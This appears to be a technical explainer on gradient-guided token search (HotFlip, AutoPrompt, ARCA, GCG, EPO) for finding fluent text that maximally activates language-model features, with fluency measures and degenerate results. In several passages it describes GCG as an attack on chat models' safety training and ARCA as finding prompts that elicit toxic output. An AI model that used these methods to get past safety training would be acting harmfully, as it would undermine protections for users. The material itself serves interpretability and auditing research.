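# Searching for fluent text that maximally activates a language-model feature

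## Features, activations and the space of possible prompts

A large language model computes many thousands of internal quantities for each text it processes, and most of them have no label. Researchers can investigate what one of these quantities tracks by looking for the text that makes it largest. They can run the model over a large collection of documents and keep the passages with the highest values, or they can build the text themselves, starting from random fragments and changing them one at a time for as long as the value keeps rising. Researchers who work on image models call the second approach feature visualization. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) call the version for text "dreaming" in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*.

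An unconstrained search produces gibberish made of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code that raise the feature's activation but that nobody would write. Newer methods therefore penalize improbable text. Anyone building such a search has to work out how to find better text among an enormous number of candidates, how to measure and maintain fluency, and whether the resulting text shows anything that corpus passages do not.

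### From tokens to features

Language models process text as tokens, which include short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 50,000 in many models. It first replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding, from a table with one row per vocabulary item. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes this lookup as a multiplication. Multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the token's position and 0 everywhere else, gives the token's row. Unlike a table lookup, this multiplication can be differentiated.

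The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, which all later layers can use. Every token position has its own sum, a vector of 5,120 numbers in Pythia-12B, the open model that Thompson and colleagues studied. Each layer contains a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Its units are the model's neurons, and a neuron's activation is a single number at each position.

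Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

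If that is right, single neurons are the wrong unit and directions in activation space are a better one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ(x) is the amount of that direction in x. The encoder computes these amounts as f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ), where Wₑ and bₑ are learned weights and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training also penalizes activity, so nearly all of the fᵢ are zero on any one token. Bricken and colleagues used this method to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 units. Each of these units is called an SAE latent. Latents correspond to a single recognizable concept more often than neurons do, though training doesn't guarantee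 this.

A search can treat a neuron, an arbitrary direction in the residual stream and an SAE latent in almost the same way, because each gives one number per token position. Bricken and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for their learned directions, but a broader usage that counts any such number as a feature suits the search better. The method of Thompson and colleagues requires only that the number be differentiable with respect to the one-hot vectors of the prompt.

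### One number for a whole prompt

A feature has a value at every token, while a search needs one score per prompt. There are three common ways to get it:

- read the value at the last token, as Cardoso and colleagues do;
- take the highest value anywhere in the prompt;
- take the mean over all positions.

Which prompt scores highest depends on how a latent's activations across tokens are reduced to a single score. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 0, 6, 0 on one four-token prompt and 2, 2, 2, 2 on another. The first prompt scores higher if we take the maximum (6 versus 2), but the second scores higher if we take the mean (2 versus 1.5) or the value at the last position (2 versus 0).

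The sensible convention depends on the feature. In *ContextBench*, a benchmark for this kind of search, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) separate local features, which activate sharply on single tokens (a detector for question marks, say), from global ones, whose activation can extend over a paragraph (a detector for French). When they tried both the maximum and the mean as the target, the mean worked worse overall, though one might expect it to suit global features. They recommend the maximum, partly because their comparison passages come from Neuronpedia, a public database whose examples have a high maximum but often a low mean. Activations from different papers are therefore not comparable until one knows which position each paper used.

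### Reading a corpus or constructing the input

The standard way to interpret a feature is a corpus search. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the feature's activation at every token, and collect the passages where it was highest, called max-activating dataset examples. A person or another language model then reads these passages and proposes what they have in common. Thompson and colleagues, for instance, took the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models.

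The top passage also provides a baseline for constructed prompts. Raw activations differ in scale from one feature to the next, and Cardoso and colleagues found much higher peak values in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They therefore divide a constructed prompt's activation by that of the strongest dataset example. An activation ratio above 1 means that the prompt activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus sample, so the ratio depends on the sample as well as the prompt.

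A corpus scan takes the same amount of compute whether it records one feature or thousands, so it is very efficient for surveying a whole SAE but inefficient for a single newly found direction. By contrast, the compute needed to construct prompts grows in proportion to the number of features. A run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one GPU for Pythia-12B, and Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds for a latent of Gemma 2 2B.

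The compute needed to scan a corpus matters less than the fact that a scan can only return text the corpus contains. If the strongest trigger is rare, such as a misspelling, the scan will probably miss it. And if two properties always occur together in the corpus, such as a subject and the language people use to write about it, readers can't tell from the top passages which one the feature tracks.

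*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses optimization to find what activates a neuron in an image network. The method starts from an image of random noise, computes how the neuron's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats. The resulting image separates what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause in photographs. Without further constraints, the image fills with high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing, much like the adversarial examples that trick image classifiers. Practitioners therefore penalize noise, jitter the image between steps, or use a learned model of natural images. Olah and colleagues place these choices on a scale from unconstrained optimization to dataset examples. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures but bring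 back the risk of misleading correlations. They also note that dataset examples show weak and middling activations, while optimization tends to return one extreme case. By optimizing several images at once, with a term that rewarded differences between them, they found that one neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

A fluency penalty on text moves the search along the same scale, away from the adversarial end and toward text like that in the corpus.

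### Why gradient ascent does not carry over to text

The image procedure needs an input that can change by small amounts. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) point out in *What does BERT dream of?* that nothing meaningful lies between the words "green" and "red". One can still run gradient ascent on the embeddings, which are ordinary vectors, but it drifts to points that belong to no token. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) found in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* that the average cosine similarity between an optimized vector and the nearest real word's embedding was 0.24, where 1 would mean the same direction.

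Poerner and colleagues had more success with the Gumbel-softmax trick. It feeds the network a weighted mixture of all the words in the vocabulary at each position, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and slowly lowers a temperature until one word dominates each mixture. They tested it on a small recurrent network trained on image captions, and the optimized five-word sequences activated their target neurons more strongly than the best sequences from the captions. For one neuron, the best caption fragment was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.4, and the optimized sequence was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", at 64.5 (the misspelling is in the model's dictionary). Another neuron seemed to detect horse racing in the corpus search, but its optimized sequence also included motorbikes, which the search had not shown. The optimized sequences were not fluent.

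Optimizing mixtures of tokens did not transfer well to BERT, a much more complex transformer model that Google published in 2018. Bäuerle and Wexler started each run from one of the ten best corpus sentences. When they replaced the final mixtures with actual tokens, they could not consistently recover even the starting activation, although some runs succeeded. In one failed run, "hands" was the best word for its position, but it lost its weight in the mixture early on and could not regain it. In another case, the words closest in embedding space to a strongly activating "for" barely activated the neuron, so the gradient gave little guidance. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic doubt about whether single neurons in BERT represent clear-cut units such as words. The methods that work on larger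 models mostly swap whole tokens instead of using mixtures.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

A penalty on improbable text needs a measure of improbability, and language models provide one because they assign a probability to each next token. For a prompt of n tokens t₁ … tₙ, the cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

CE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Cross-entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy. A perplexity of 40 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick among 40 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean more predictable text.

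Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts. To find the typical cross-entropy of text that long, they ran Pythia-12B on 12-token slices of the Pile and got a mean of 3.7 nats, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

| Cross-entropy (nats per token) | Perplexity | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 40 | An average 12-token slice of the Pile |
| 4.8 | 121 | One standard deviation above that average |
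| 6 | 403 | The upper limit of ordinary text for Thompson and colleagues |
| 10.8 | 50,000 | A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 |

These perplexities look high next to the figures developers report for long documents because the texts are short, and the model has almost no context to predict from at the start of a text.

In Thompson and colleagues' search on one neuron in layer 12, the prompt "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un" has a perplexity of 85 (4.4 nats) and an activation of 4.95, while "WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un" has a perplexity of about 14,600 (9.6 nats) and an activation of 6.78. The first prompt's perplexity is well inside the normal range, but the prompt still doesn't make sense. A limit of 6 nats therefore excludes jumbled tokens like the second prompt without ensuring that the remaining prompts are meaningful. Perplexity also depends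 on which model computes it, and that need not be the model that contains the feature.

### The size of the space

With 50,000 tokens and 12 positions, there are 50,000¹² possible prompts, or about 2 × 10⁵⁶. Hardly any of them are fluent. The probabilities that a model assigns to all 12-token texts add up to 1, and a text at or below 6 nats per token has a probability of at least e⁻⁷². There can therefore be at most e⁷² such texts, about 2 × 10³¹, which is fewer than one prompt in 10²⁵ even by the loose limit.

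Both sets are too large to enumerate, so practical methods start from one or a few prompts and improve them by small edits. There are about 600,000 ways to replace one token of a 12-token prompt. With Thompson and colleagues' settings, a run tests 76,800 candidate prompts in about 200 seconds. At that speed, trying every replacement once would take 26 minutes, and repeating this for 300 rounds, the length of their runs, would take more than five days for one neuron. By contrast, one backward pass through the model gives a gradient for all 600,000 one-hot entries.

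## Predicting the effect of replacing one token

Replacing a token swaps one embedding vector for another and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The gradient of a feature's activation roughly predicts how the swap will change that activation. The prediction is often wrong, so most search algorithms use it only to pick a few replacements, which they then test by running the model.

HotFlip, AutoPrompt, ARCA and greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) led to the current methods. Researchers built them to fool text classifiers, extract facts from a model, or make a model produce a particular output. They also work with any other differentiable score, including the activation of a neuron or SAE latent.

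### The first-order estimate

Suppose that a position in the prompt holds a token with embedding u. Keep all the other tokens fixed, and write f(e) for the feature's activation when this position has the embedding e. Close to u, a straight line approximates f well:

f(e) ≈ f(u) + (e − u) · g

Here g is the gradient of f at u, a vector that holds the rate at which the activation changes with each coordinate of the embedding. If we swap in a token with embedding v, the change we should expect is

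predicted gain = (v − u) · g

This is the first-order estimate. It uses the slope of f and ignores the curvature.

The vector g doesn't depend on the new token, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute it. Ranking 50,000 tokens then takes 50,000 dot products, which a GPU does as a single matrix multiplication.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this estimate to text, using one-hot vectors. A swap changes the one-hot vector by −1 in the old token's entry and +1 in the new token's entry, so the predicted gain is the gradient at the new entry minus the gradient at the old one. The embedding is the one-hot vector multiplied by the embedding table, so these gradients are v · g and u · g, and their difference is again (v − u) · g. One backward pass to the one-hot vectors therefore gives the estimate for every possible replacement.

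In an example with two-dimensional embeddings, the current token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, 2), so the one-hot gradient at the current token's entry is 0.5. There are three candidates, and the last column shows the gains we assume from running the model on each.

| Candidate embedding | One-hot gradient entry | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
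| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 3.5 | −0.4 |

A search that used only the estimate would choose (0, 2) and lower the activation. Testing the two candidates with the highest estimates would show the error, and the search would choose (1, 1) instead, but this would take two more forward passes.

The failed candidate is also the one furthest from the current embedding, which reflects a general weakness of the method. A dot product grows with the length of the step, so the method tends to give its most extreme predictions to distant tokens, where the straight-line approximation is least reliable.

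First-order estimates can be quite accurate when the change is gradual. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, that shrank one token's residual-stream vector at one layer by a chosen fraction and measured how far the log-probability of the model's answer to a maths problem fell. Among the tokens and layers with the largest effects, the median fall was within about 10% of the first-order prediction. This result doesn't carry over to token swaps, because replacing a token changes the vector's direction as well as its length.

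When an SAE latent is inactive, the ReLU in its encoder is flat, so the gradient is exactly zero and every swap has a predicted gain of zero. A search can avoid this by ranking swaps by their predicted effect on the encoder's value before the ReLU, which still has a slope.

The same formula is useful wherever exact tests would take too many forward passes. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses it to estimate how much each token of a text contributes to the score from a reward model, a network that grades responses. The exact method replaces each of the N tokens in turn, which takes N forward passes, while the estimate takes one backward pass.

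### HotFlip

Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to fool a neural classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. They tried to raise the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct topic a low probability. In one story about the township of Soweto, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%.

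HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as a series of flips, because every later character in the word shifts by one place. An edit with many flips would get a high score just because of their number, so the method divides the score by √(2N), where N is the number of flips.

HotFlip uses beam search to find several edits that work together. In each of r rounds, it takes a new gradient for each of the b best partly edited texts and extends them with the flips that have the highest estimates. It scores a series of edits by adding up their estimates. The search takes on the order of b × r forward and backward passes. An exact search would need a forward pass for every character of the alphabet at every position in the text, for each text in the beam and each round.

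HotFlip, using a beam of 10 and changing up to 10% of the characters, fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the test stories, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. When they required only 50% confidence, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People classified the altered stories almost as accurately as the clean ones (85.71% against 87.49%).

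The attack was much less successful when it swapped whole words. To preserve meaning, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8, and they excluded common function words. With one or two swaps, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. A search for text that activates a feature doesn't need to preserve meaning, so it can use the whole vocabulary. But this involves large jumps in embedding space, for which the estimate is least reliable.

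### AutoPrompt

HotFlip chooses between competing flips without measuring their exact effects. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) added this measurement. The method was designed to test what a pretrained model had already learned, without training it further. It turns a task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The prompt contains the input (a film review, for instance), followed by a few "trigger" tokens and a blank. The words the model predicts for the blank indicate its answer, such as "positive" or "negative".

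The same triggers have to work for every review, so the score is the probability of the correct answers over a batch of examples, and the gradient combines all the examples in the batch. At each step, AutoPrompt does the following:

1. It computes the estimate for every token in the vocabulary at one trigger position.
2. It puts the k tokens with the highest estimates on a shortlist. In the sentiment experiments k was 10 or 100.
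3. It tries each of them in the prompt, runs the model, and keeps the best one.

Making the shortlist takes about the compute of one forward and one backward pass, and testing the candidates takes k forward passes. Shin and colleagues tested them on a different batch from the one that produced the shortlist. They also returned the prompt that did best on held-out data, which guards against triggers that happen to suit one batch.

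On a standard set of film reviews, AutoPrompt's triggers raised the accuracy of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, from 85.2% with a handwritten prompt to 91.4%. The best triggers were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which is gibberish because AutoPrompt doesn't penalize improbable text. On a test of factual recall, AutoPrompt reached 43.3%, compared with 34.1% for the best earlier method that used a single prompt.

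Later descriptions sometimes misstate what AutoPrompt changed. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that language models handle abnormally, lists using embedding gradients instead of one-hot gradients as one of AutoPrompt's improvements over HotFlip. The algebra above shows that the two gradients give the same ranking, so the improvement must come from testing more than one candidate.

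GlitchMiner handles the unreliable estimate by considering only tokens near the current one, where a linear approximation is more accurate. This is reasonable for its purpose but would be risky for a feature that responds to one rare word, because that word may be far from the current token.

### ARCA

In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) searched for pairs of prompts and outputs, such as a harmless-looking prompt that a model continues with an insult. Their algorithm, ARCA, edits the prompt and the output together. At each position in turn, it ranks the vocabulary, computes the exact score of the top 32 tokens, and keeps the best one. The score combines a measure of the target behaviour with the log-probability of the output given the prompt.

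ARCA changes the estimate in two ways that matter for searches on features. First, it averages the gradient over several tokens. HotFlip and AutoPrompt compute the gradient at the token currently in the prompt, so it describes the slope only around that token. ARCA puts 32 random tokens in the position, computes the gradient at each in one batch, and ranks every candidate by v · g̅, where g̅ is the average gradient. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and improves it for distant tokens.

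They tested this by searching for prompts that would make GPT-2 (762 million parameters) produce particular toxic comments. For three-token comments, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29%, and a method based on the Gumbel-softmax trick 4%. These figures exclude comments that no run of any method produced. Because the output was fixed, ARCA and AutoPrompt differed only by averaging in how they ranked tokens, so the experiment is good evidence that averaging helps. But the score was the probability of an output, so it's unclear whether the estimate for a neuron or an SAE latent would improve as much.

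The other change concerns the probability of the token that is being replaced. In a text, each token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it, and it also has a probability of its own given the tokens before it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding includes only its effect on later tokens. At the last position there are no later tokens, so the gradient is zero and all candidates look equally good. ARCA splits the log-probability into two parts:

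log p(token and later text | earlier text) = log p(token | earlier text) + log p(later text | earlier text, token)

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so one forward pass gives the first term on the right exactly for the whole vocabulary. ARCA needs the estimate only for the remaining term. In a task that required a non-toxic prompt and a toxic output, both of which could change, ARCA reliably found examples and AutoPrompt found none.

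The same split applies to a fluency penalty, since the cross-entropy of a prompt is a sum of such log-probabilities. A word that makes the following words more predictable may be very improbable itself, and a gradient that leaves out the word's own probability doesn't account for this.

Jones and colleagues also added a fluency term to some of their searches, because the prompts were "often unnatural or gibberish". The term is the prompt's negative cross-entropy, excluding the first token, and they tried weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. They also fixed the opening words of some prompts, such as "She said". One prompt they selected from these searches, "call bullies cattle bc", is recognizable as English but not a complete sentence. GPT-2 continued it with "they are cowards".

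In their algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), Thompson and colleagues take the simpler approach of using the gradient of the whole objective, including the fluency penalty. They expect that computing the fluency part separately, as the AutoDAN attack does, would probably make the penalty more reliable, but it would also add a setting to tune.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

Zou and colleagues published GCG in 2023 as an attack on the safety training of chat models, and it has become the usual starting point for searches on features. Cardoso and colleagues describe its steps, which for a feature's activation are as follows:

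1. Start from a prompt, usually of random tokens.
2. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient for every token at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Create a batch of new prompts. Each is a copy of the current prompt with one change: a random position gets a random token from its shortlist.
5. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the prompt with the highest activation.
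6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

ARCA works on one position at a time, while GCG compares changes at many positions in each round, so a position where no change helps doesn't use up a round. GCG also samples at random from the shortlist instead of taking the tokens in order, so the estimate only has to separate promising tokens from the rest, not rank them exactly.

With a 12-token prompt and k = 512, the setting Thompson and colleagues used, the shortlists contain 6,144 swaps, about 1% of the 600,000 possible. Each prompt in their population gets 32 new versions per round, so the search tests about one in 190 of the shortlisted swaps.

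The best shortlist size isn't clear. Thompson and colleagues used k = 32 in their work on attacks. In their rough experience, a smaller k makes the search converge faster but leads to much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a small k to reach a promising region quickly and raising it later, when improvements are harder to find. They hadn't tested this systematically. They also point out that GCG computes the gradient only at the current prompt, and mention ARCA's averaging as a possible improvement.

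Shortlisting replacements and testing them exactly can also show which tokens in a finished prompt matter. At each position, Thompson and colleagues take 32 replacements from the gradient's shortlist and measure the activation with each one. If even the best replacement lowers the activation sharply, the feature depends on that exact token. If only the worst one does, the position matters but other tokens would work there too. They found that a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B depended on the tokens near the end of its prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

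Researchers still use the same combination for attacks. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), a study of how language models cope with damaged text, uses the first-order estimate to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, then tests them directly.

### How good the estimate is for SAE latents

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, balanced across layers and levels of difficulty. SAE latents are the kind of feature that interpretability researchers now study most. The team had already run GCG on these latents with six prompts in parallel. For each latent, they took the prompts that had ended with the highest and lowest activations and went back through the saved versions of both.

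For each saved prompt, they generated 128 candidates with one token changed. They drew 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates, twice the usual shortlist. For the other 64, they ignored the gradient and sampled from the model's next-token predictions, leaving out the least likely tokens, which together held 5% of the probability. They recorded which candidates raised the activation and where those tokens ranked by gradient. Both methods started from the same saved prompts, so neither could benefit from having reached a better prompt earlier.

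Tokens at all 1,024 ranks of the gradient's shortlist were about equally likely to raise the activation, but the top-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient estimate is noisy but occasionally picks out exceptionally good tokens.

The even spread covers only tokens that the gradient had already shortlisted. To check the ranking as a whole, Cardoso and colleagues also sampled tokens uniformly from the entire vocabulary, and in that sample the tokens with better estimates produced more of the improvements. The estimate is useful for cutting the vocabulary down to a shortlist, but within the shortlist it is a poor predictor of which tokens will help at all.

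This agrees with what Thompson and colleagues noticed about k. A small shortlist contains the tokens that produce the largest gains, so the search improves quickly. A large one adds many tokens that are about as likely to help but usually help less, which is useful once the large gains have run out.

The gradient ranking had a different weakness on candidates from the model's own predictions. Many of the candidates that raised the activation had the best gradient ranks, and the middle ranks each contributed a similar, smaller number. But a second peak appeared at the very bottom of the ranking, among tokens that GCG would never have tried. Cardoso and colleagues found that these were mostly punctuation and formatting.

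Part of this peak may come from how they sampled candidates. Language models predict punctuation very often, so many of the 64 candidates were probably punctuation marks. The counts show how many improvements fell in each range of ranks, not what fraction of the candidates there succeeded, so we can't infer from the peak how likely a badly ranked comma is to help. Some do help, though, because every replacement counted had raised the activation when the model ran on it.

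Testing more candidates from the shortlist wouldn't fix this, because the missing tokens aren't on it. A search has to get them from a source other than the gradient. In each round, Cardoso and colleagues' algorithm, ADAPT, uses either gradient-based swaps or tokens sampled from the model's predictions, with equal probability.

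## Degenerate optima: high activation without insight

A search can find text that strongly activates a feature without showing what the feature responds to. For example, the strongest prompt that Thompson and colleagues found for one neuron in layer 2 of Pythia-12B was "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". Its activation is 6.71, compared with 2.59 for the best prompt with a perplexity below 100, but its perplexity is about 157,000, three times that of a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

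A degenerate optimum is a prompt that scores highly on the search's objective but doesn't show what the feature responds to in ordinary text. It meets two conditions:

- The activation is high, for instance close to or above that of the strongest dataset example.
- A reader who uses the prompt to predict which ordinary texts activate the feature gets the answer wrong, or can't make a prediction at all.

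A search that is stuck in a local optimum usually fails the first condition. Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10, each time from a different random prompt, and the highest activation per run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. A better search algorithm would help with runs like the one that ended at 2.4. It wouldn't help with degenerate optima, because a stronger search is also better at finding uninformative ways to raise the activation.

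Surprising prompts can also be informative. The same layer 10 neuron responds to "example", and a search with EPO showed that it also responds to "exmaple". Few readers would have guessed this, but people do make this typo, so the prompt helps readers correctly predict how the neuron responds to ordinary text.

### Forms of degenerate prompt

**Jumbled tokens** are the usual result of a search without a fluency penalty. Graham and colleagues accept prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 nats, a range they based on human-written text. Only 124 of the 306 prompts that GCG produced for SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B fell within that range.

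**Repetition.** In EPO runs on Gemma 1 2B, one SAE latent responded to the word "quite", and some of its strongest prompts were mostly that word repeated. These prompts show which word activates the latent, but not whether it responds differently to "quite good" and "quite a few".

A fluency penalty doesn't reliably prevent repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a prompt is one word repeated 12 times. The first occurrence might have a cross-entropy of 9 nats, the second 5, the third 2, and the other nine 0.2 each. The average is about 1.5, well below the 3.7 nats per token of ordinary 12-token text, so Graham and colleagues also set a lower limit on cross-entropy.

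The position at which the search reads the activation can also encourage repetition. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that fires only on the token "foo". If a search reads the activation at the last token and builds the prompt by adding tokens at the end, "foo" is always the best next token, and the result is "foo foo foo". Changing the words before a single "foo" might have raised the activation further.

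A repetitive prompt sometimes accurately shows what a latent responds to. For example, another latent in Gemma 1 2B seems to respond to a token that occurs several times.

**Tokens that match the feature's direction.** One of the strongest prompts for this repetition latent also included "shenan", the start of "shenanigans", which occurred only once. Prompts for another latent, which responds to "hmm", contained "unwarran", the start of "unwarranted". The "hmm" latent's direction raises the model's score for "unwarran" as the next token, and the repetition latent's direction probably does the same for "shenan".

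A token that the direction promotes as an output can also raise the activation as an input. Gemma uses the same table to embed tokens and to score possible next tokens, so the embedding of such a token points partly along the latent's direction. These runs scored prompts by the dot product of the residual stream with that direction. The token could therefore raise the score just by being in the prompt, whether or not the latent detects anything related to it. (Fluency scores can also favour odd word fragments at the start of a prompt, but that is a problem with measuring fluency.)

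Some searches maximize the model's output instead of an internal feature. The target is usually a token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. Thompson and colleagues maximized the gap between the logit of a chosen token, such as "dog", and that of its strongest competitor. The search often just repeated the target several times, so they rejected every prompt that contained the letters "dog" in upper or lower case. EPO then found prompts such as "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", whose gap of 3.24 makes "dog" about 25 times as probable as the next most likely token. This prompt isn't a sentence, but "canine" at least shows an association that the model has learned.

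A search can find token sequences that no typed text would produce, because a tokenizer splits a given text in one fixed way, while a search can put any tokens next to each other. If the vocabulary contains "example" as one token and also the pieces "ex" and "ample", a search can place the two pieces side by side. The printed prompt reads "example", but the model processes a sequence that would almost never occur in training. Converting the prompt to text, tokenizing it again, and comparing the tokens exposes this. If the tokens differ, the activation that counts is the one for the new sequence.

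**Glitch tokens** are in the vocabulary but almost or entirely missing from the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found them while optimizing prompts to make GPT models produce a chosen output. They clustered the token embeddings and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre, and the same strange strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute".

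Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens and found 374 that the models had trouble repeating. They called about 241 of these "merely confused". Many were word fragments, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". The other 133 or so produced evasions, insults or unrelated words. They tentatively suggest that the models struggled with these tokens because the tokenizer's vocabulary came from raw web text, including online shops and game logs, while the models' training text was more carefully selected. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) reports such tokens in various models.

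Training has barely adjusted the embedding of a glitch token, so its effect on a feature may be close to arbitrary. The typing test doesn't catch these tokens, because typing " SolidGoldMagikarp" produces that token. It's easier to remove them from the vocabulary before the search, and the 133 strangest are only about 0.3% of the tokens.

### How often searches take shortcuts

Graham and colleagues use the term "specification gaming" for prompts that score well but miss the score's purpose. They counted such prompts in a task built from short stories. In each story, the search can rewrite one sentence to make the model continue the last sentence with a target word instead of the natural one. The score is the difference between the two words' logits.

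One story is about a politician's healthcare plan, which economists find to be "sound" or "rash". The target was "rash", and EPO wrote "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so this sentence makes "rash" more likely in its medical sense, not in the sense of a hasty policy. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, which changed the likely next word from "secure" to "vulnerable".

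The team inspected a random sample of 20 stories by hand. Their table gives the following numbers of stories with each shortcut:

| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning of the target | Reversed the implication with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |

EPO-Assist is a variant in which a language model periodically rewrites the search's candidates. The team's written summary differs slightly from the table, mentioning only one case of a second meaning for EPO and GCG. The team also found one inserted target word in the sentences by GPT-4o, which they prompted directly for comparison.

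Most of the outputs the team inspected, across all methods, contained none of these shortcuts. But EPO's three counts add up to half of its stories if no story was counted twice. The sample is also small, so eight stories out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 22% and 61%.

Inserting the target word is the most common shortcut and the easiest to block, since the search can discard any candidate that contains it. Second meanings are harder to block because nobody can list them all in advance.

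Graham and colleagues sorted informative shortcuts from artefacts by hand, because some shortcuts show how a latent really behaves. For example, an SAE latent that supposedly tracks a concept may activate strongly on a spelling pattern.

### How unrelated tokens add up

Jumbled prompts may work because of superposition. With more features than dimensions, the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the value that the network reads for feature j as

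vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

Here h is the activation vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is the amount of that feature in the input. The first term is feature j's own amount. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

Suppose 40 other features are active, each with strength 5, and each overlaps with vⱼ by either +0.05 or −0.05. Each then adds or subtracts 0.25. If the signs are random, as they roughly might be in ordinary text, most contributions cancel and the total is typically about 0.25 × √40, or 1.6. If a search chooses tokens that make all the signs positive, the total is 10, even though feature j is absent.

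*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that a model can learn a negative bias, which removes small false signals caused by interference. The bias in an SAE's encoder can do the same. With a bias of −4, the ordinary interference of 1.6 disappears, but the coordinated interference still produces an activation of 6. A search that maximizes the activation increases the total interference until this protection fails.

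Experiments support this account for small networks and image classifiers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial inputs as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks in which they could calculate the best possible attack from the features' directions. Attacks found by a gradient method closely matched the calculated ones (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When the network had enough dimensions to keep all its features at right angles, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

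An attack that made an image classifier classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". These changes followed from the overlaps between the classes' directions. The relationship was strong when the classifier had to represent ten classes in two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and weak when it had ten dimensions (0.16).

It's less certain that interference explains jumbled prompts for language models. Stevinson and colleagues made small changes to real inputs, while a prompt search replaces whole tokens and often starts from random text. They also showed only that superposition is enough to cause this vulnerability, and other causes may matter more in large models. Still, interference would explain why EPO and GCG can produce strongly activating prompts whose tokens have no connection with each other or with the feature's top dataset examples.

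### Tests for artefacts

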